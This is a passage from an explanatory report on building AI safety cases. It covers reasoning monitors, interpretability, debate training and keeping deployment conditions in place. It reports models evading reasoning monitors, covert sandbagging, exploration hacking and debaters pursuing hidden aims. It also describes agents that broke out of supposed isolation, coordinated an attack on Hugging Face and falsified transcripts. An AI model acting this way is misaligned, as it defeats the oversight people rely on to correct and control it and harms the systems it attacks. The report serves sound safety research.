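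Even a perfect score on these tests wouldn't show that a monitor works. Faithful reasoning can be too compressed for a monitor to follow, and reasoning that leaves out one influence on the answer may still reveal a harmful plan. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats computation to text and text to monitor as separate steps, each with its own limits, and a safety case would need evidence for both.

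OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that monitors working from the model's reasoning are substantially less effective for Astra than for OpenAI's previous model. The table compares the two models using figures from the card. The AI Security Institute made the second and third measurements.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its reasoning (texts of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
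| The same ability in the institute's test | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it can solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate failures on dangerous-knowledge questions that a monitor of its reasoning catches, when the model has instructions to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The last row matters for inability arguments, which depend on the model trying its best. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly if Astra tried to. These models had been instructed to sandbag, so the result concerns Astra's ability to sandbag, not its tendency to do so.

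One experiment came closer to measuring a tendency. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning but not its actions. Astra wrote much less reasoning, though nobody had asked it to hide anything, and some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the actions caught every attack.

The evidence is more encouraging for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra maths problems that took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens (word fragments) to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly while writing software. Astra solved some of the problems, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work. A developer could therefore still argue that a harmful plan complex enough to need written reasoning would show up in the text. The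 argument covers fewer plans as models learn to do more without written reasoning, and the developer has to show that causing the harm in question would require it.

OpenAI doesn't yet know why Astra got better at controlling its reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly grade the reasoning in any significant way during training, and quite confident that a change in the model's design isn't responsible. It says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the card doesn't state the limit.

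Other developers report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, but that its reasoning is still legible and free of spontaneous obfuscation. Anthropic keeps finding some unfaithful reasoning in its audits, though less in more powerful models. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say that their team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that written reasoning is often unfaithful. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, written two months later, predicts that within a year written reasoning will very probably no longer serve its present purpose.

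Both could be right, because the reasoning a model writes down can be honest even if the model writes down less and less of it.

### The sceptical view and the replies

Some researchers doubt that interpretability will ever provide much support for a safety argument. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an early critique, argued that anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it. AuditBench's results so far are consistent with that view.

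Neel Nanda's criticism carries more weight because Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind and helped found the field. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written partly in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Nanda argued that people rightly see the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally deep ones in interpretability. The tools miss things, and researchers have no correct answer to check their explanations against. Models also seem to contain many minor, messy rules of thumb alongside their cleaner structure. Researchers can find signs of deception, but failing to find any proves little, because nobody can say whether understanding 90% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule deception out.

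Nanda thought no current method would be highly reliable for systems far more capable than people. For nearer-term systems, Nanda recommended interpretability as one imperfect layer among several, useful because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. According to an interview with Wiblin, Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of interpretability is probably dead.

One commenter on Nanda's essay replied that partial understanding could be enough. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, where any deception might be. But another commenter pointed out that the best explanations so far account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they cover. Others doubted that the rebuilt model would be safe even with 99.9% understood, since a feature may not mean quite what its label suggests.

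Another reply was that developers only need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. That would take much less than a full inventory, but it assumes that the detector misses about the same share of deception in each generation. This assumption may fail if more capable models are better at evading the detector.

Critics also objected to Nanda's preference for reading the chain of thought, because future models might reason in a form people can't read. Astra has strengthened that objection. If written reasoning keeps shrinking, developers will need a replacement, and OpenAI names monitoring of activations as one candidate. Interpretability would then matter more to safety cases even if the tools didn't improve.

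Nanda is probably right about proving absence. The criticism is much weaker against the other two uses, where a developer can investigate a hit or test a specific doubt without understanding the whole model.

### Results that would make internal evidence usable

A reviewer could begin to give internal evidence real weight if researchers produced these results:

1. Blind audits on a large mixture of harmful and harmless models, with published rates of misses and false alarms.
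2. Similar success on models whose bad tendencies emerged during ordinary training, and on models that learned them in several different ways.
3. A clear gain over the best methods that use no internal access, with the same investigator and the same amount of time.
4. A measure of how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers, with a reason to think that the unexplained part can't cause the harm in question.
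5. Detection that still works when a model has instructions to evade the detector, or when someone has trained it to do so.
6. A fresh check of the detector on each new version of the model, in conversations as long as those in real use.
7. For written reasoning, test results on all five of Davies and Bearman's conditions at each release, with raw reasoning available to outside reviewers, and evidence that the model could not cause the harm without writing its plan down.

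## Arguing from how a model was trained

Behavioural tests sample what a finished model does, and interpretability partly shows how the model works. A developer could instead argue from how the model was trained. If honest answers always received more reward than dishonest ones, and training found the behaviour that receives the most reward, the finished model should be honest, even on questions whose answers nobody can check.

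Researchers call the theoretical core of this argument an asymptotic guarantee. Resolution, a non-profit research organisation, describes it as an assurance that a training method converges to a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such guarantees exist for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, but none exists for neural networks.

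The most detailed attempt to build a safety case this way is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving wrote in 2025. The system is an AI agent slightly better than people at AI research, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one to two weeks of human work, and sends back something like a research paper. Staff then reset the data centre. The developer has to defend four claims:

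1. The model has become good at a debate game.
2. Being good at the game implies being mostly honest.
3. The model stays honest in use.
4. The use tolerates the errors that remain.

"Honest" here means giving correct answers, so a sincere mistake counts as an error too.

### How debate training works

In debate training, one AI system answers a question, a second attacks the answer, and a judge who may be much weaker than either decides which one wins the reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the answer is a large change to a program. The second system claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, the second replies that the company runs a different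 version, and the judge only has to check the version number.

Each round narrows the dispute, so a judge can settle a question without understanding most of it. In the original 2018 theory, a judge with modest computing power can use a debate between perfect debaters to decide any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation took. But that result assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and much of the later theory tries to remove that assumption.

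### Whether the model has learned to play well

The first claim is that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing how it debates. The developer would offer a proof that debaters of realistic size can debate this well, and records showing that further training brings little improvement. Training can also stall at a mediocre strategy, so the developer needs evidence that the model isn't failing to explore better ones. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues call this evidence an exploration guarantee and say nobody yet knows how to get one.

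They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying behaviour that training would reward. Suppose a debater knows of a serious bug that would win it the debate, but prefers that people not learn about bugs of that kind. It raises minor complaints instead and wins 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. If the model mentions the bug in one debate in a million, and training runs for 10,000 debates, training has about a 1% chance of ever rewarding this behaviour. The developer sees the win rate level off at 60% and concludes that the model has learned all it can.

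In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models can resist training in this way. They taught openly available models to underperform on certain biology and AI research tasks, then tried to recover the lost ability with reinforcement learning. The models with the strongest habit of underperforming resisted, while still doing well on other tasks. Monitors could tell them apart from models that were simply weak, and training on examples of good answers quickly restored their performance. As with sandbagging, that remedy needs good answers to copy, which developers using debate would often lack.

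The researchers had to train this behaviour into the models, so the experiment doesn't show that it arises by itself. Jang and colleagues also found that frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training. They seem to have more trouble acting consistently on such a plan than forming it.

One check in the sketch is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, it probably wasn't holding back. However, both debaters come from the same model, so the opponent might be holding back too.

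A more basic objection is that a model may be unable to learn the best strategy, even if it tries. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier theory studies debaters who already know how the judge decides. In this paper, the debaters have to discover the judge's rule from verdicts. In some of its examples, debaters who compete never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These examples are constructed, and nobody knows how common such cases are in practice. But they show that proving good play exists isn't enough to support the first claim.

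### Whether good play means honesty

People can't check the model's hardest answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that would be far too large to run. In that procedure, a judge would consider every possible argument and counterargument. The developer would first prove that well-played debate gives nearly the same answers, then argue that those answers are mostly true.

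The main obstacle to the proof is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find efficiently. People discovered it in experiments at OpenAI, which Irving describes in an interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours recorded on 29 June 2026. Participants debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, plausible argument. The honest debater suspected a flaw but couldn't say where it was, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out.

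Prime numbers give a cleaner example. Take a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. The dishonest debater says it is prime, splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that exactly one of those ten claims is false but can only guess which. The dishonest debater then splits the range the opponent picks into ten more. After six rounds, an opponent who guesses each time finds the flaw in one debate out of a million.

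Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then has to pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator gives each range a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't gain much by challenging these estimates.

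This works only for arguments that can tolerate small errors, a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. A proof with a thousand steps that must all be right has ρ = 1,000. When the only available argument is unstable, the prover loses even if its answer is right. This makes the method less useful, but it still doesn't reward false answers.

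The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the paper's academic co-authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated 23 July 2026. Less than a month earlier, Irving had told 80,000 Hours that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments. The corrected theorem is a theoretical advance, but its conditions are demanding. At equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, provided that two conditions hold on nearly all questions: stability, and the prover's ability to answer every smaller claim. Each can fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where *d* is the depth of the debate. For 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and a depth of six, that limit is about one question in 1.6 million. Training also has to come equally close to the best achievable payoff. These conditions are sufficient, and looser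 ones might work in practice, but nobody has shown that they do.

The proof also doesn't show how to find a good estimator. It shows that there is one that needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, as long as each round has few claims (each extra claim multiplies the bound on computing power by at least eight). But the proof's procedure for constructing the estimator uses the true answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to answer.

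### Whether the judge is good enough

Even a perfect debate protocol rewards whatever the judge accepts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect the judge's random mistakes to average out during training, but worry about systematic ones, such as a bias that a debater can learn to exploit. They propose trial debates on questions with known answers, though success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where nobody can check the answers. A model would also imitate the human judges during most of the training, so the developer needs evidence that it imitates them accurately and doesn't collude with the debaters.

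Lechner and colleagues found that wrong verdicts can cause a disproportionate number of mistakes. For any constant *d* greater than 1, they construct a problem on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes when every verdict is right. With *k* wrong verdicts, every learner makes at least on the order of *d* times *k* mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers with occasional errors, the best methods eventually make mistakes at about the same rate as the errors. The wrong verdicts in this result can fall anywhere, so random errors may still average out, but the result does make systematic errors look worse.

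The best evidence from real training is in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

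However, the critic needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. The first two claims of the safety case can then conflict, because if the judge has an exploitable weakness, a model becomes less honest as it gets better at the game.

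Results also depend on who judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate helped human judges but had mixed effects on AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. A developer that replaces human judges with a model can't assume that debate will still help.

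None of these experiments tests the long, branching debates described in the theory. Kenton and colleagues mainly used a single critique, sometimes followed by a reply. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for hours. Obfuscated arguments may therefore become a problem only with more capable models.

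### Whether honesty lasts and how many errors are tolerable

A model that was honest in training may get unfamiliar questions in use, or behave differently once training appears to be over. The sketch addresses this by continuing to train the model while it is in use. Debaters evaluate every answer and action, and the developer updates the model at regular intervals. The evidence for the third claim is mostly a record showing that this process is set up properly and runs often enough.

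The strongest objection is that an update corrects the model only after it has acted, which is too late if one action can cause a disaster. The argument therefore holds only for low-stakes uses, where the few decisions between updates can't do much damage. For the finished research paper, the sketch adds a separately trained checker and accepts the paper only if it passes every one of several debates. If each debate independently has a 10% chance of missing a flaw, the chance that three debates all miss it is 0.1%, but three debates are no better than one if the judges can't recognise that kind of flaw at all.

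The fourth claim compares the number of bad actions with the number needed to cause harm. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and one in a thousand is bad, or about ten in total. If successful sabotage needs at least 50, the run looks safe. But the developer would get that threshold from threat modelling, which may miss a shortcut. The model might also learn to do more damage with fewer actions as training continues.

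This comparison also assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its alignment team's research agenda that the worst case is a model that can choose where its errors fall. Over 100 runs, the same average rate allows a thousand bad actions, and a scheming model could take them all in one run. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the model to coordinate across runs, but copies of one model might make the same choice without communicating. The developer therefore needs a limit on errors in each run, which an average doesn't provide.

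### Dividing the work between research groups

The agenda, published in May 2025, matches these gaps to existing research fields. Complexity theorists can look for protocols that don't need stability, and cognitive scientists can study how to help human judges. Machine learning researchers can build models that deliberately underperform in training, then test ways to detect them.

The team's example of a useful division is "eliciting bad contexts", which means finding the circumstances in which a model would behave badly. Interpretability researchers can work on that narrower goal without explaining the whole model, and researchers who design debates can meanwhile assume it will be solved. The two lines of work may turn out to be incompatible, for example if the interpretability method finds bad contexts only in models too small to debate well. One reader of the agenda didn't expect debate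 to work but thought many of the sub-problems would be worth solving anyway.

The institute also funded outside work. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, from a fund of about £27 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a Stanford project on making the outcome of training more predictable, which bears on the first claim. Another project, led by economists, studies rules and incentives for AI systems. Both were only starting, so the grants are not yet evidence of results.

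UK AISI has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Irving and Pfau, two of the sketch's four authors, are among the founders of Resolution, which plans to continue this line of research and have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its researchers hope to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then bring real training closer to those assumptions. Experiments would still be needed to cover the remaining gap.

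### What a complete version would show

If researchers solved every listed problem, the developer could argue that this agent gives correct answers to most research questions and makes too few errors in any run to sabotage a paper. That would be valuable because companies already want AI systems to do safety research, and a false result there could lead them to trust a more dangerous system later.

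The conclusion would still be narrow. The sketch covers only one of three dangers in detail and leaves the other two, malicious code and escape from the data centre, to similar arguments. A second copy of the model, which advises researchers but can't run code, needs its own case because it could manipulate them. The sketch also excludes systems far more capable than people and questions that involve value judgements. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues have early ideas for high-stakes uses, such as debating many candidate actions before the agent takes one, but are far from confident in them.

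A model that gives only correct answers can also still choose among them. Several research plans may be equally sound, and the model could always recommend the one that makes future systems harder to monitor. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can pursue a hidden aim through its choice among acceptable statements while still winning. In their example, the aim is to reveal information unrelated to the question. The debater may reveal very little in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for a persistent slant across rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

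The institute's agenda includes a broader remedy called unexploitable search, which would make a model choose at random among equally good answers so that it can't favour the ones that serve another purpose. Deciding which answers are equally good is difficult, because a model that ranks them itself could hide its preference in the ranking.

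## Specifying and holding the conditions of use

The AI agent in the debate sketch works in an offline data centre, which staff reset after each run. If the data centre had an internet connection that nobody knew about, the agent could cause harm that the safety case doesn't cover and that no theorem about debate would rule out.

Every safety case holds only under certain conditions of use. Researchers need to describe those conditions precisely enough to work out what follows from them, and then keep the real system within that description. DeepMind's reviewers found wording like "Staff use the model internally" too vague to reason from, though such a condition is easy to keep true. A precise condition, such as "The agent can't reach the internet", takes more work to maintain because someone has to make it true and notice if it stops being true.

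### Why the scope is hard to state

Buhl, Sett and colleagues want developers to say which later changes the safety case allows for and which would require a new case. Developers should also list their assumptions, such as that jailbreaks won't defeat some safeguard, and any excluded uses, such as medical diagnosis. A developer that excludes a use may have to explain how it will prevent that use.

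Specifying the conditions of use is manageable for a railway signal, which does one job in a place its makers can inspect. But users decide what a general-purpose model is for, and nobody can assess every risky situation individually. Even the possible set-ups are too numerous to test, since 20 optional tools, each on or off, give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If one of those tools lets the model write and run programs, the model can also build tools beyond those 20.

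Further training is another difficulty. Buhl, Sett and colleagues' sketch ties the margin for it to 10% of the computing power used in the original training, or 10²⁵ operations. Developers can measure computing power easily, but it is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. In the AI Security Institute's sandbagging study, training on a single correct answer was enough to restore the abilities models were hiding. If customers can download a model, the developer may never find out how they trained it.

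New users can invalidate a safety case even if the technology stays the same. An argument that a model gives novices little help with hacking doesn't cover experts, whom the model might help much more.

### Narrowing the scope or keeping it broad

Buhl, Sett and colleagues describe two possible responses. Developers can write safety cases for particular applications instead of for general release, or researchers can improve risk assessment and safeguards until a broad scope is defensible. They point out that a broad scope, if justified, benefits both developers and society because people can use the model for more things.

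Narrowing the conditions of use doesn't work well for a general assistant. Suppose the safety case covers writing and study help but excludes advice on handling dangerous chemicals. Users can still type such requests, so the developer needs a filter to block them. If the assistant has a billion interactions a day, one in 10,000 is out of scope and the filter catches 99% of those, about 1,000 still get through every day. The safety case then depends on the filter's reliability instead of the model's behavior on these requests. That reliability is easier to measure, but the developer still has to establish it. The filter may also miss a request that someone has split into harmless-looking parts.

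A developer can keep the scope broad by arguing about harms instead of uses. An inability argument does this, because a model that can't help make a weapon can't do so in any conversation. But developers are becoming less able to make that argument as models improve. OpenAI's simulations based on real conversations offer some support for a broad scope when failures are frequent and mild. Neither approach works yet for catastrophic misuse of a very capable assistant.

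A coding agent used inside one company is better suited to a narrow scope. The company knows who its users are, controls which code the agent can change and can log what it does. The company could claim that no change reaches customers without approval from a second person, and check this against its records. But the scope will drift. Employees may connect the agent to their email or give it wider permissions to save time. If the company sells software, a bad change could also affect people outside the company.

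OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access. The narrow scope made it practical to withdraw the model, though it hadn't prevented the failures. Withdrawing an assistant that millions of people rely on would be much harder.

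A safety case covering every company that buys a coding agent would have to assume the most permissive set-up any customer might choose. A developer would probably do better to supply a case for the model alone, which each customer could complete for its own systems.

Narrowing the conditions of use therefore helps most when something other than the model's cooperation enforces the boundary. If only an instruction keeps an agent out of the payroll system, the developer still needs evidence that the agent follows instructions.

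### When a safety case expires

A developer can give a safety case an expiry date, name events that would trigger a revision, or do both. Buhl, Sett and colleagues give a new jailbreak and a significant enhancement to the model after release as examples of triggers. Expiry dates are easy to enforce but arbitrary, since a new prompting method could add a year's expected progress in a week. Triggers tie revisions to changes that have happened, but they work only if someone notices those changes.

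Buhl, Sett and colleagues recommend tracking indicators, which are measurements that can reveal problems with particular claims in the safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of harmful requests. After release, staff check 10,000 such requests and find that the model answered 300. If the claim were true, the model would have answered about 100, and chance would rarely raise that above 120 or 130. The claim is therefore false, and the developer has to re-examine every conclusion that depends on it.

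Indicators are less useful for rare disasters, because the first bad measurement may be the disaster itself. Developers need earlier signs, such as an agent's blocked attempts to leave its permitted area, a monitor that has stopped running, or a new unauthorised connection.

Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic safety cases", which developers update as data arrive. This requires the developer to link each indicator to a claim and set a limit for it beforehand. If a measurement crosses the limit, the claim loses its support until someone reviews it. Software could do much of this bookkeeping, but a harm nobody thought of has no indicator. A developer under commercial pressure could also loosen a limit each time a measurement crossed it, so outsiders would need to see the limits and any changes to them.

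Some aerospace and autonomous vehicle companies already use safety cases to manage risk throughout a system's life. Frontier AI developers have mostly revised their safeguards after something went wrong, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. They have also acted on findings about what their models can do. After determining on 7 August 2026 that its Astra models might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements.

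### An assumption of isolation that failed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what can happen when a condition of use is false. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models and wrongly assumed that most of the agents couldn't reach the open internet and that agents working on separate tasks couldn't communicate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls and compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

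METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope of the investigation.

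OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation before relying on it. The agents defeated it by exploiting flaws unknown at the time, so the validation had shown only that the isolation withstood the attacks OpenAI had tried. The number of agents also matters, and METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If each of 10,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one would escape would be about 63%. The real situation was worse, because an agent that found a way out could tell the others.

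The loss of isolation also undermines other evidence. METR found that the agents together reached milestones none of them could have reached alone. Tests of single agents would therefore underestimate what the group could do, and statistical formulas that assume independent runs no longer apply.

OpenAI ran these tests without all the protections on its public products, partly because it wanted to see what the models could do. In a test it designed afterwards, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Even a sound safety case for the public product would therefore have given reviewers very little information about the same model in the test environment. Good elicitation often requires weaker safeguards, so the most informative tests of dangerous abilities also depend most on isolation.

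Company policies can have a similar gap. The model behind most of the attack was for internal research only. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models the company has released, but it covers models used internally only in some cases.

In late May, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. In early July, security staff responded to a related incident, fixed the problems they knew about and let the hacking tests resume. The leaders handling that response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

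In a written safety case, the May observation would have been a defeater for the claim that the agents were isolated. That might have helped, but only if the people who saw it had known which claim it contradicted and had the authority to stop the tests.

The incident also casts some doubt on logs, which a developer would normally use to show that a boundary held. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale.

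### OpenAI's pause and its September guidelines

OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research environments, tested them with attacks, and extended monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

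Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but in its own post it cited both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for urgency. OpenAI's policy already committed it to pausing development if a model reached the "Critical" threshold. To that extent, the pause is an example of a company following a trigger it had set in advance.

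Keeping conditions in place takes a lot of computing power. In the same post, OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Developers will therefore be tempted to leave it off wherever the risk seems low. Before July, OpenAI monitored mainly the work it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor the hacking tests.

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines under which a team must produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes them in detail for a Chinese financial news site. The documentation covers how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another staff member then writes a dissent, looking for flaws and assessing the risk independently, and the training team must reply. The head of research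 or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run stops automatically. OpenAI was still implementing these rules when it published them.

Some of these measures produce evidence about safety, while others only determine who acts on it. The table shows what each measure provides on its own and what could make it more informative.

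| Measure | What it yields by itself | What would make it more informative |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation before a run continues | An argument that others can check | Test and red-team results for each claim |
| Written dissent | Specific doubts about the argument | Trials in which dissenters look for planted flaws |
| Veto for each senior reviewer | A power to stop the run | A record of when reviewers used it and why |
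| Automatic halt for unanswered alerts | A rule about what happens next | Unannounced drills that time detection and stopping |
| Tamper-proof records of agents' actions | Evidence of what the agents did | Attempts by a red team to falsify the records |
| Experiments on the causes of misbehaviour | Evidence about which training led to it | Outside checks that the planned fix removes the cause |

The dissent is the most promising of the procedural measures because it could reveal doubts that the training team missed. Its value depends on whether staff feel free to write a damaging one. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal from OpenAI and the communications around it made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. All three have a stake in the dispute, but if even a few staff had good reason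 to be afraid, a mild dissent would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the safety case is strong or that its critic is being careful.

The automatic halt would have done little about some of the warnings before the break-in. It applies when nobody acknowledges an alert, but in May and early July people saw signs of trouble without understanding how serious they were. Another guideline fits those failures better. It requires OpenAI to have a plan to pause all related runs at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the safety case, though someone still has to recognise that the problem is relevant.

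The speed of the response to suspicious activity also matters. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting such activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Under those targets, agents could keep working for an hour after the system first detected the activity.

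In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, a step towards stating the conditions for each. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), states that training now takes place offline and that work stops automatically if monitors detect a model reaching the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but this doesn't include the time people need to notice a problem and decide to act.

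### What research would have to deliver

Developers need models of the environment detailed enough to support predictions. Each model would list everything an agent can reach, including shared services, other agents and the people who act on its advice, and show what else becomes reachable if any one component fails. The eleven-component diagram that DeepMind's reviewers drew by hand is a start. But real systems change daily, so software would have to generate the model and test it by trying connections that shouldn't work.

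The map should also show where a model's outputs are used. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) describes a guideline that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example to generate training data or grade other models. Without such a record, a developer could withdraw the misaligned model without removing its influence on the next one.

They also need measured failure rates for safeguards. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of escaping takes about 30,000 independent attempts without an escape, by the formula used earlier for clean tests. Showing that the chance of any escape among 10,000 agents is below 5% would take roughly 600,000. The attackers in these trials must be at least as capable as the agents and must be allowed to cooperate, since the July agents did. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training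 environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its improved isolation, and they still found weaknesses. Trials like these could provide the failure rates if developers published how many attempts they made and how many succeeded.

Researchers would have to test safeguards together, including the staff who respond to alerts, and not just measure each one separately. An isolation system that fails once in 10,000 runs and a monitor that misses 1% of escapes would together let through one unnoticed escape per million runs, but only if their failures are unrelated. An agent able to break out may also be better than average at hiding from the monitor.

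OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. The estimate is useful but weaker evidence than a blind trial, because the company made it after studying what the agents had done. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, what caused the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would reliably address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. During that time, developers could test the new safeguards on unfamiliar incidents, with people who didn't design the safeguards deciding what the agents attempt.

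Researchers need to run experiments to set rules for when a change voids a safety case. They could take models with completed safety cases and make one change at a time, such as a new tool, different instructions, a small amount of further training or access for a new group of users. They would then repeat all the tests and record how often the original conclusion still held. With enough examples, a developer could approve minor changes after a short check and require a new safety case for the kinds of change that often overturned the original conclusion. Until such data exist, developers must either repeat the whole assessment after every change, which few would have the resources to do, or guess which changes are harmless.

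## Stating the claim and measuring confidence in the argument

A developer with good tests, a well-understood training process and a secure data centre would still have to decide exactly what to claim and how confident to be that the claim is true. Safety engineers have worked on both questions for decades without settling them. Some also think that AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without the methods that made it useful.

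### Three forms of top-level claim

The top-level claim can be a limit on risk, a comparison with another system, or a statement about what the model can't do.

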